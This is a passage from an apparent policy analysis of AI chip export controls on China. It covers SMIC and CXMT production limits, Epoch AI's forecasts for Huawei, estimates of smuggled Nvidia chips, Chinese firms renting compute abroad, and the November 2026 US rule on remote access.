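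By this method SMIC has reached what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process (the name refers to a generation of technology and no longer to the size of anything on the chip). Epoch AI compares SMIC's and TSMC's best processes by how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit in each square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million, and the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next step should increase density by only about 20%, while TSMC plans two further generations by 2029. Epoch expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

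A teardown of a Huawei phone processor already on sale gives some support to this picture. The chip, made with N+3, was denser than its predecessors but remained significantly less efficient than foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

The lack of EUV also affects how many working dies SMIC can make. Defects are scattered over a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that spoils 30% of 137-square-millimetre phone chip dies would spoil 88% of 800-square-millimetre dies. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies, which measure only about 400 square millimetres. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would produce more than three times as many good ones. Each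 does less computation, but the total compute from each wafer would still roughly double. The 30% is an assumption, so the ratio matters more than the percentages, but the higher output from smaller dies explains why Huawei's 2026 chip does less arithmetic than its 2025 one.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's capacity limits Ascend production. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. All of that capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, so Huawei would need only a modest share. But Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that limited capacity constrains China more immediately than chip design does. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that mass-produces 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei has to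 share SMIC's capacity with its competitors.

SemiAnalysis was probably right that in 2025 China had more dies than memory to go with them. But Huawei builds the 950PR without HBM, and each one still needs two dies from SMIC, so dies could become the scarce part if Chinese designers make more chips of that type. SMIC's published figures don't show whether this will happen. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* reports that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that number covers all of its processes, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the growth came mainly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

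### CXMT's reasons to make something else

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. At the end of 2025 it had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, estimates that only about 5,000 of those went to HBM. It projects that HBM capacity will reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

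Wafers are only part of the problem, because HBM is also hard to make. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 are usable and that 70% of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expect lower yields for taller stacks. Heat, warping and cracked dies cause trouble even for the much more experienced Korean companies.

CXMT also makes more money from ordinary memory than from HBM. Ordinary memory was so scarce in 2026 that the company's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter, and a wafer produces more than three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM. The prospectus for its share listing does not mention HBM. In forecasting 100,000 wafers, Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will push the company to make more HBM than it would choose to. A government racing for AGI would presumably push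 harder than that, but pressure alone could not improve the yield.

Estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 differ widely. Grunewald and Akula guessed in February that it would be enough for about 600,000 chips, while Epoch AI's model gives Huawei enough for 240,000, with less memory on each. Even Epoch's number may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping memory under its own name with no supplier named.

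Huawei is also designing its own memory. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the data-connection density of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Huawei's researchers plan to present it at a conference in San Francisco in February. UA.News' *Huawei plans AI memory with 4,096-bit interface*, which relays a Korea Herald report, says that nobody outside the company knows how far along the work is or whether Huawei could make the chip economically.

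### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce compute equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6%. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch bases its estimate of Chinese memory on SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT will devote to HBM. It applies a yield and allows five months between the start of a wafer and a finished chip. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and adds a little from XMC, a smaller memory maker. Epoch then divides this memory by the amount on each chip to get the number of chips, and converts that to H100e. It does the same for Nvidia, starting from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

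In 2026 Nvidia's production of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should cut the HBM gap to 11 to one, but Nvidia's chips will by then do about nine times as much calculation per gigabyte, so its overall lead only halves, to about 100 to one. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year, and Nvidia nearly a hundred million.

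Smuggling would do little to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers expand enormously and give 30% of their wafers to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

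Huawei's chips are projected to trail Nvidia's in performance by three to four years until at least 2030. The 950DT has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with performance close to that of the B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024. Since SMIC's process will hardly improve in the meantime, Huawei will need larger dies or more of them in each package. It also plans to stack logic dies, but not in Ascend chips before 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so.

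### How far to trust it

The projection depends on assumptions about what Huawei will put in its chips. A forecast for 2026 that counted only HBM would have been off by a factor of two, because Huawei found a way to sell chips without HBM. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips, but that plans can change when memory is scarce enough. Such chips would raise Huawei's H100e count by more than its useful computing capacity, since H100e measures arithmetic and doesn't count the time a chip spends waiting for data.

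Epoch's estimate for Huawei on Chinese HBM alone rises to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 if output is measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory. Huawei also links more chips together. Its next system joins 8,192 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks, and a well-organised workload could use the extra chips to make up for the weakness of each one. But Huawei has not published measurements of how quickly data crosses the whole network, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this closes.

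Huawei's chips probably lag Nvidia's by more in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is weaker. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs may improve Huawei's software as they use it more, and export controls give them a reason to, but Epoch AI judges that it remains years behind.

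Epoch's cost comparison assumes that a 950DT would sell for about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. On that assumption, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. By September Huawei was quoting $37,000, which raises the ratio to more than six.

These forecasts are not fully independent, because Epoch's memory estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer counts, so an error in those counts would affect both. Epoch's comparison with Nvidia is the right one for a contest over world markets, but a defector needs enough compute for its own project, however much Nvidia sells to everyone else. The 880,000 H100e forecast for Huawei in 2026 is about one and a half times the computing power of the H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. A government that put a whole year's Ascend production into a single project would have a very large cluster by 2025 standards, though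 its chips would be weak and its software immature.

### Why machines take longer to matter than parts

A ban on memory takes effect when the stockpile runs out, but a factory can keep using its lithography machines for years after the maker stops selling new ones. Without new machines, the factory cannot expand or move to a better process, and the effect becomes clear only after competitors have made that move.

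Buyers of machines also have more ways round a ban. SMIC could print finer patterns with its old equipment by using more passes. American rules have often exempted Japanese and Dutch suppliers, whose governments have followed six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to order years' worth of equipment in the interval. CXMT did this in 2024, when it was not on the list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. Grunewald and Akula say it was left off after extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of an equipment maker, and they cite an estimate that it has enough machines to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

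| What suppliers withheld | What the Chinese buyers fell back on | When the loss began to matter | Denial lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, from December 2024 | 13 million stacks | Summer 2026 | 18 to 21 months |
| Tools for making HBM, from December 2024 | Machines bought in advance, and Japanese suppliers | After 2026 or 2027 (forecast) | Two to three years |
| EUV machines, from 2019 | Older machines and extra passes | 2024 for the supply of dies, about 2028 for chip performance | Five to nine years |

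By 2024 SMIC's difficulties were bad enough that Huawei went to TSMC for dies, and the lack of EUV was probably one of several causes. The effect of lacking EUV grows for the rest of the decade, because TSMC improves while SMIC stays where it is. Epoch AI expects chip performance to replace memory as the main limit on Huawei by about 2028, nine years after the Dutch decision. Nine years is an upper estimate of the delay, because the weakness of the dies would have shown earlier if memory had been plentiful.

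Suppliers could also shorten the lag by withholding maintenance. Grunewald and Akula want the United States to press the Netherlands to ban servicing of all ASML machines already in China. Lithography machines need regular servicing, so without it output should begin to fall as they wear. Nobody has tried this on a large scale in China, and how fast output fell would depend on how many spare parts the factories had and whether local engineers could replace ASML's.

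The equipment controls would matter against a defector from a joint project mainly if the partners had imposed them years before the breach. Members that had never built their own chip industries would start out as if such controls were already in place. But if the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea defected, it would take an important part of the supply chain with it.

### Whether a cutoff speeds up substitution

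The controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. SMIC's factories ran at 68% of capacity in early 2023, and the company was still cutting prices in 2025 to keep its market share. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of SMIC's recovery to export controls, which kept Chinese demand for AI chips away from TSMC. It cites a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms spent 30% of their AI chip budgets on local products and planned to raise this to 46% within a year.

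Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei has also set up its own equipment maker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

Chinese state media make a stronger claim. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes unnamed industry observers who call the move to domestic chips "irreversible" whatever Washington does and expect much greater breakthroughs within three years. SMIC's record sales are weak evidence for this prediction, because the article attributes them to demand for power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers. These parts do not replace an Nvidia processor, though AI data centres need them in large numbers.

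It is harder to show that the controls made Chinese companies learn faster. CXMT was founded in 2016, eight years before the HBM controls, and Hefei's city investment funds provided about 80% of the money for its first phase. The company took nearly ten years to make an annual profit. Wang and colleagues trace its technology to patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and to engineers who had worked for foreign companies. Even without the controls, China would have wanted its own memory industry, though CXMT might have had less reason to attempt HBM.

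Some substitution also only appears to undermine the controls. A firm that buys Ascends because it cannot get Nvidia chips raises Huawei's revenue but gets less compute for its money. Huawei's growing share of spending therefore overstates how much of the lost compute it has replaced. Prices for HBM and Ascend boards rose in 2026, as did H200 server prices, so Chinese suppliers were not yet catching up with demand.

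The controls have probably brought Chinese chip independence closer, though nobody can measure by how many years. Patel and colleagues, who favour tight controls, expected CXMT to make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year once it converted enough of its factories, and called the conversion inevitable. But such substitution takes years even when the government pays for it and the companies have a head start. A defector hoping to finish within a year or two would gain little from it, except where it could redesign its chips around parts it could already buy, as Huawei did with the 950PR.

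## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Chinese factories need years to replace the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China, but smugglers can deliver chips that Nvidia has already made. Typically, a company in a country where Nvidia can legally sell the chips orders servers, and some of them then go on to China. Nobody keeps a full count, so all figures for the trade are estimates.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch is 90% confident that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American AI developer xAI had at the time. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips at the low end of the range, but at the high end it would have supplied more of China's compute than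 legal imports and Chinese factories combined. Epoch counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms use in data centres abroad.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch started from public allegations in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute. One is an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers, apparently made by the American company Super Micro. Epoch counts these servers as 141,000 H100e. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could list only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

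Prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations in court, and a chip missing from a data centre in Malaysia may not be in China. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting. Taking the midpoint for each case leaves about 150,000 H100e of known smuggling.

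To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch divides the known amount by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been detected. Its central guess for this rate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. This simple division gives results close to those of Epoch's much more complex simulation, so the detection rate must account for most of the spread in its estimates.

| Detection rate | 150,000 H100e divided by that rate | Result of Epoch's simulation |
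|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 | 180,000 (low end) |
| 25% | 600,000 | 530,000 (median) |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.6 million (high end) |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch based its guess on studies of tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It chose a higher rate than is typical of some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. One of the study's notes puts the top of the detection range at 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the low end of the smuggling estimate but hardly affect the rest.

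The known cases make the high end, 1.6 million H100e, look less likely. Without Super Micro and Megaspeed, they come to about 30,000. Even if nine in ten small schemes had gone unnoticed, they would add up to only about 300,000. Reaching 1.6 million would require prosecutors and journalists to have missed several networks as large as the alleged Super Micro scheme. That is possible, but networks that large leave a lot of evidence.

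Small schemes probably go unnoticed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years, less than a hundredth of the value of the alleged Super Micro scheme. C4ADS says these counts "almost certainly understate" the trade because it tallied only chips that the documents named.

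### Counting the sellers

Epoch also estimated the total from the market inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in mid-2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

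The range is wide because Epoch knows little about how many chips each seller handles. It allows for anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year, and some traders may exaggerate their sales to reporters.

Epoch's headline estimate is a weighted average of the two approaches, with more weight on the known cases. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two approaches are unrelated. The errors may be related, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

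Other estimates are similar but add little independent support. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch took its method of counting sellers from them. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100e, and his calculation started from their 2024 figure.

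### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A Chinese importer therefore has little reason to hide a server from customs, while whoever sends it from Malaysia has a strong one. At the prices in Epoch's case list, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100e if the servers all held H100s, or 180,000 with the mix in the Super Micro case. The gap supports the idea that the trade is large, but it is not enough to tell whether the total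 is nearer 290,000 or 1.6 million, because it covers one route and probably includes some of the chips in the known cases.

Two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than chip smuggling. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, has documented a large and growing gap between what the United States reports importing from China and what China reports exporting to the United States, partly because US imports are under-reported. In Malaysia's case, a server that travels through a third country could also appear differently in each country's records. Only a more detailed breakdown of the shipments could distinguish these explanations from smuggling.

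So many servers now pass through Malaysia that diverted ones are hard to spot. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of this trade was probably legitimate, because Malaysia was building many data centres and some buyers were hurrying to buy before a new American rule took effect.

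Customs seizures are small compared with the trade gap. In October 2026 Malaysian officers stopped 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 there in June. If the whole trade gap was smuggling, the October shipment was worth about three days of smuggled goods.

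### How long diversion ran before charges

One scheme to smuggle servers into China began around October 2023, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026, about 29 months later. By then a front company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years, and prosecutors say most of them went to China.

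Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and a third defendant is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant.

Epoch notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the public charges in March 2026. The time to an indictment therefore overstates how long smugglers can work undisturbed. But inspections were not reliable. According to the indictment, Sun helped deceive a Commerce official in December 2025 about servers that had already gone to China.

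In a separate case in Florida, the Justice Department alleges that four people exported Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025. Officers arrested them on 19 November 2025 (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025), 26 months after the alleged conduct began.

Even the largest hardware can go missing for about a year. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found evidence of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the rack, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Such racks can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang once claimed they were too big to smuggle, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

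These cases cover only schemes that investigators found, so they are no evidence about schemes that are still running. They suggest that a defector hoping to finish within a year would face little trouble from prosecutors in that time, and that only holds on shipments would take effect soon enough.

### How smuggling responds to price and legal supply

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought compute equivalent to 159,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, but the average chip was nearly twice as powerful because smugglers had switched to Blackwells. Smuggled compute can therefore grow as fast as Nvidia's chips improve, even if the number of smuggled chips hardly rises.

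The ban on the H20 in April 2025 probably contributed to the rise in smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100e, or 15,000 a month. Legal H20 sales had supplied about 220,000 H100e in little more than a year, a similar monthly rate. But some of the smuggled chips would have arrived without the ban, so the increase in smuggling did not fully replace H20 sales.

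Prices help explain why smuggling continued while Nvidia could still sell the H20. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for those 220,000 H100e of H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e. The smuggled chips in the Financial Times report cost about $23,000 per H100e, even though grey-market sellers often charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For a lab that wanted to train models, a smuggled Blackwell was a much better buy. The H20 still sold because it ran models well and was legally available in large numbers.

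When Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. Beijing then restricted H20 purchases, and Epoch could not tell whether the grey market recovered. One episode is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some buyers smuggle only because they can't buy chips legally. A total cutoff would end legal purchases for everyone, so Chinese demand for smuggled chips would be higher than ever.

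Higher demand raises the price of smuggled chips more reliably than it raises the number smuggled. In October 2026, an H200 server in China cost roughly $110,000 per H100e, nearly five times the price of smuggled chips in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because the chips differ and AI hardware had become scarce everywhere, but if smugglers could have expanded easily, competition would have lowered the price.

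### Whether smuggling could supply a sudden effort

The fastest burst of smuggling on record is in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100e in roughly three weeks. If one network could keep up that pace for a year, it would smuggle about 500,000 H100e, as much as Epoch estimates was smuggled in total in 2025.

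A defector that started looking for smugglers on the day of the cutoff probably could not arrange such a burst, because it would have no network. The burst moved a fifth of everything the front company bought in two years, but the scheme had already been running for a year and a half. A defector that planned ahead could set up a network, but it would do better to spend the money on legal chips while its partners were still selling them.

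The total is also small for a race to AGI. All the chips smuggled in 2025 would be under 5% of 10 million H100e, the bottom of the range that Belfield projects for a frontier training run in 2030. A smaller project could use them, but they would need to be in one place. Vendors told reporters that orders were typically 200 to 300 chips, with a few in the thousands. A determined government could seize or buy the chips to gather them, but that would take time and attract attention.

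Smugglers also depend on legal deliveries to nearby countries, which suppliers can stop. On 19 November 2026 the US government tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia. By 1 December Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The instruction came less than two weeks after the rule change, but more than two years after reporters first described the trade. Suppliers who expected a defection could prepare such a pause in advance. It would hurt lawful customers in those countries and would not affect chips that had already arrived.

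The same measure would be harder to use against some of the countries that Forethought would invite into a joint project. If Germany defected, for instance, chips could reach it from France or the Netherlands without a customs check. The other members would have to restrict sales to most of the European Union or trust its governments to watch every buyer.

### Do the controls still bind?

The case that export controls work despite smuggling rests on China's small share of the world's AI compute. Since 2022, about 10% of that compute has ended up in China, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

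A rough estimate of the leak rate assumes that, without the controls, China would have kept its earlier 26% share of Nvidia's revenue and had the same share of the world's compute. If the 660,000 H100e smuggled into China is 3% of the world's compute, the total is about 22 million, and China's share would have been about 5.7 million. China got about 1.1 million from legal imports and its own factories, so the controls would have blocked about 4.6 million. Smuggling replaced about 14% of that, or between 6% and 35% across Epoch's range. The true rate may be higher, because Chinese companies might not have kept pace with the growth in American spending, in which case the controls blocked less.

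A Chinese lab that has to pay several times the normal price for smuggled chips gets much less compute for its budget, even if it can find every chip it wants.

Sceptics can reply that a rival does not need a quarter of the world's chips. The median estimate of smuggled compute is about what xAI owned at the end of 2025, and xAI was training models near the frontier. Smugglers also deliver the newest chips, which the controls were mainly meant to keep out. The trade also seems to be fairly open inside China. A Shanghai bank accepted the rack of Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and a leasing firm owned by a local government agency lent money against another Blackwell server.

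Both arguments can be right, since one concerns a whole economy and the other a single project. But the comparison with xAI overstates how useful the smuggled chips would be to one project, because xAI had its chips in a few large data centres and could order more, while the smuggled chips arrived over two years and went to many buyers. The Shanghai site is among the largest destinations anyone has identified. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Chinese central bank records list at most $270 million of equipment pledged as collateral by companies linked to the businesswoman behind the site. If all of that equipment were Blackwell servers at mid-2025 grey-market prices, it would be about 12,000 H100e, or 2% of Epoch's median.

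## Computing power rented from data centres outside China

A Chinese company that cannot buy Blackwell chips, and does not want to smuggle them, can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia that bought them legally. The company's engineers send their programs and data over the internet and collect the results. Because the renter never holds the hardware, the supplier can cut off its access, which it cannot do with chips it has sold. That should make renting the easiest channel to close, but the US government took about four years to write a rule against it.

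### Why the early controls missed it

Export controls govern shipments of goods, software and technical information, and a company that sells computing time ships none of these. BIS had told cloud companies this in guidance, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2022 ban on sending the best chips to China therefore did not cover renting out a chip that stayed in Singapore.

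The October 2023 rule came closer to restricting rentals. It also covered chips exported to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer equip its own data centre in Malaysia. But it left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese firm that rented it from a Malaysian owner. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting appeared to be legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

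Megaspeed, the Singapore company in Epoch's smuggling estimate, built its business on this gap. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and sold computing capacity in Southeast Asia to large Chinese technology companies. The processors Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites equal about 190,000 H100e, if they have the same mix of models as the missing ones.

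BIS could have limited remote access earlier through conditions on chip export licences but had not done so, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie suggests that the gap may have been deliberate, because rentals let US officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American firms and left Washington a restriction to threaten later. This is Carnegie's inference, not a stated policy. Licence conditions would have had limited reach, because most chip exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026.

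### How much Chinese firms rent

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms rent about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Each known site was given a range of possible sizes. The most important was a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Other ranges covered Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. A multiplier allowed for unreported rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a random value from every range, and the spread of the totals gave the estimate.

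The multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate in Epoch's smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk considers the rental figure the most uncertain part of its count, and all four major American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. A companion article estimated China's total compute from the amount needed to train and run Chinese models, and reached the same figure, about 2.8 million H100e. This supports the total but not the rental figure, because more smuggling and less renting would give the same sum.

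*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals revealed by journalists and company statements. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and chips used by American AI labs, which left about 9 million. Chinese firms could not plausibly rent all of these, and King thinks the true figure is close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate. But the lower bound is only 7% of the rentable chips, and cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationality.

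IFP estimates that remote access provides 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal story. The remote share is higher in ChinaTalk's figures, at more than a third. Before the new rule, IFP had expected its estimate of the remote share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

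Renting therefore raises the leak rate considerably. If the controls blocked 4.6 million H100e, which is a rough assumption, smuggling replaced about 14% of that. The million rented H100e in ChinaTalk's figures would replace another 22%, bringing the total to more than a third. This somewhat overstates the leak, because a company like ByteDance, with many users outside China, would rent some foreign capacity even without controls.

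During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and the engineers can be far away. The delay in sending data over long distances is therefore an unconvincing reason for ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs. A company can also carry its data to the chips. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* says engineers from one Chinese company reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained models there and planned to bring the models home. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

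Some of the best Chinese models may also have been trained on rented or smuggled chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which none of them could legally have imported into China. It is unclear from his post how they got access to the chips, and the claim is based on only one person's research.

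### The rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies should have to identify their foreign customers, but the requirement never took effect. In January 2025 the administration tried instead to limit the number of chips abroad through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere.

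According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule let buyers in 18 allied countries import chips without limit. Officials would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. TPP is the measure of chip speed used in American rules. Megaspeed alone imported more than twice that many processors, so the allowance would have severely limited the rental business in Southeast Asia.

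Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS did not enforce it. American allies and technology companies, including Nvidia, had objected to the rule.

The replacement took 18 months. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a rule on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, but the draft did not settle the conditions for using American chips in overseas data centres, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. That month Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, which could hinder smuggling but not rentals.

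In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would have extended export controls to remote use of chips. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported it, apparently because it believed it needed new legal authority. The bill had not become law when the Commerce Department acted without it.

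### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

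The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, or four of Nvidia's recent 72-chip racks. Data centres that pool their computing power over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between sites. A Chinese lab that wanted 100,000 H100e without a licence would need at least 132 separate sites, and it could not link them for a single training run.

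Suppliers must also check their customers' customers. If a data centre will not say who is renting its chips, the supplier must assume it needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

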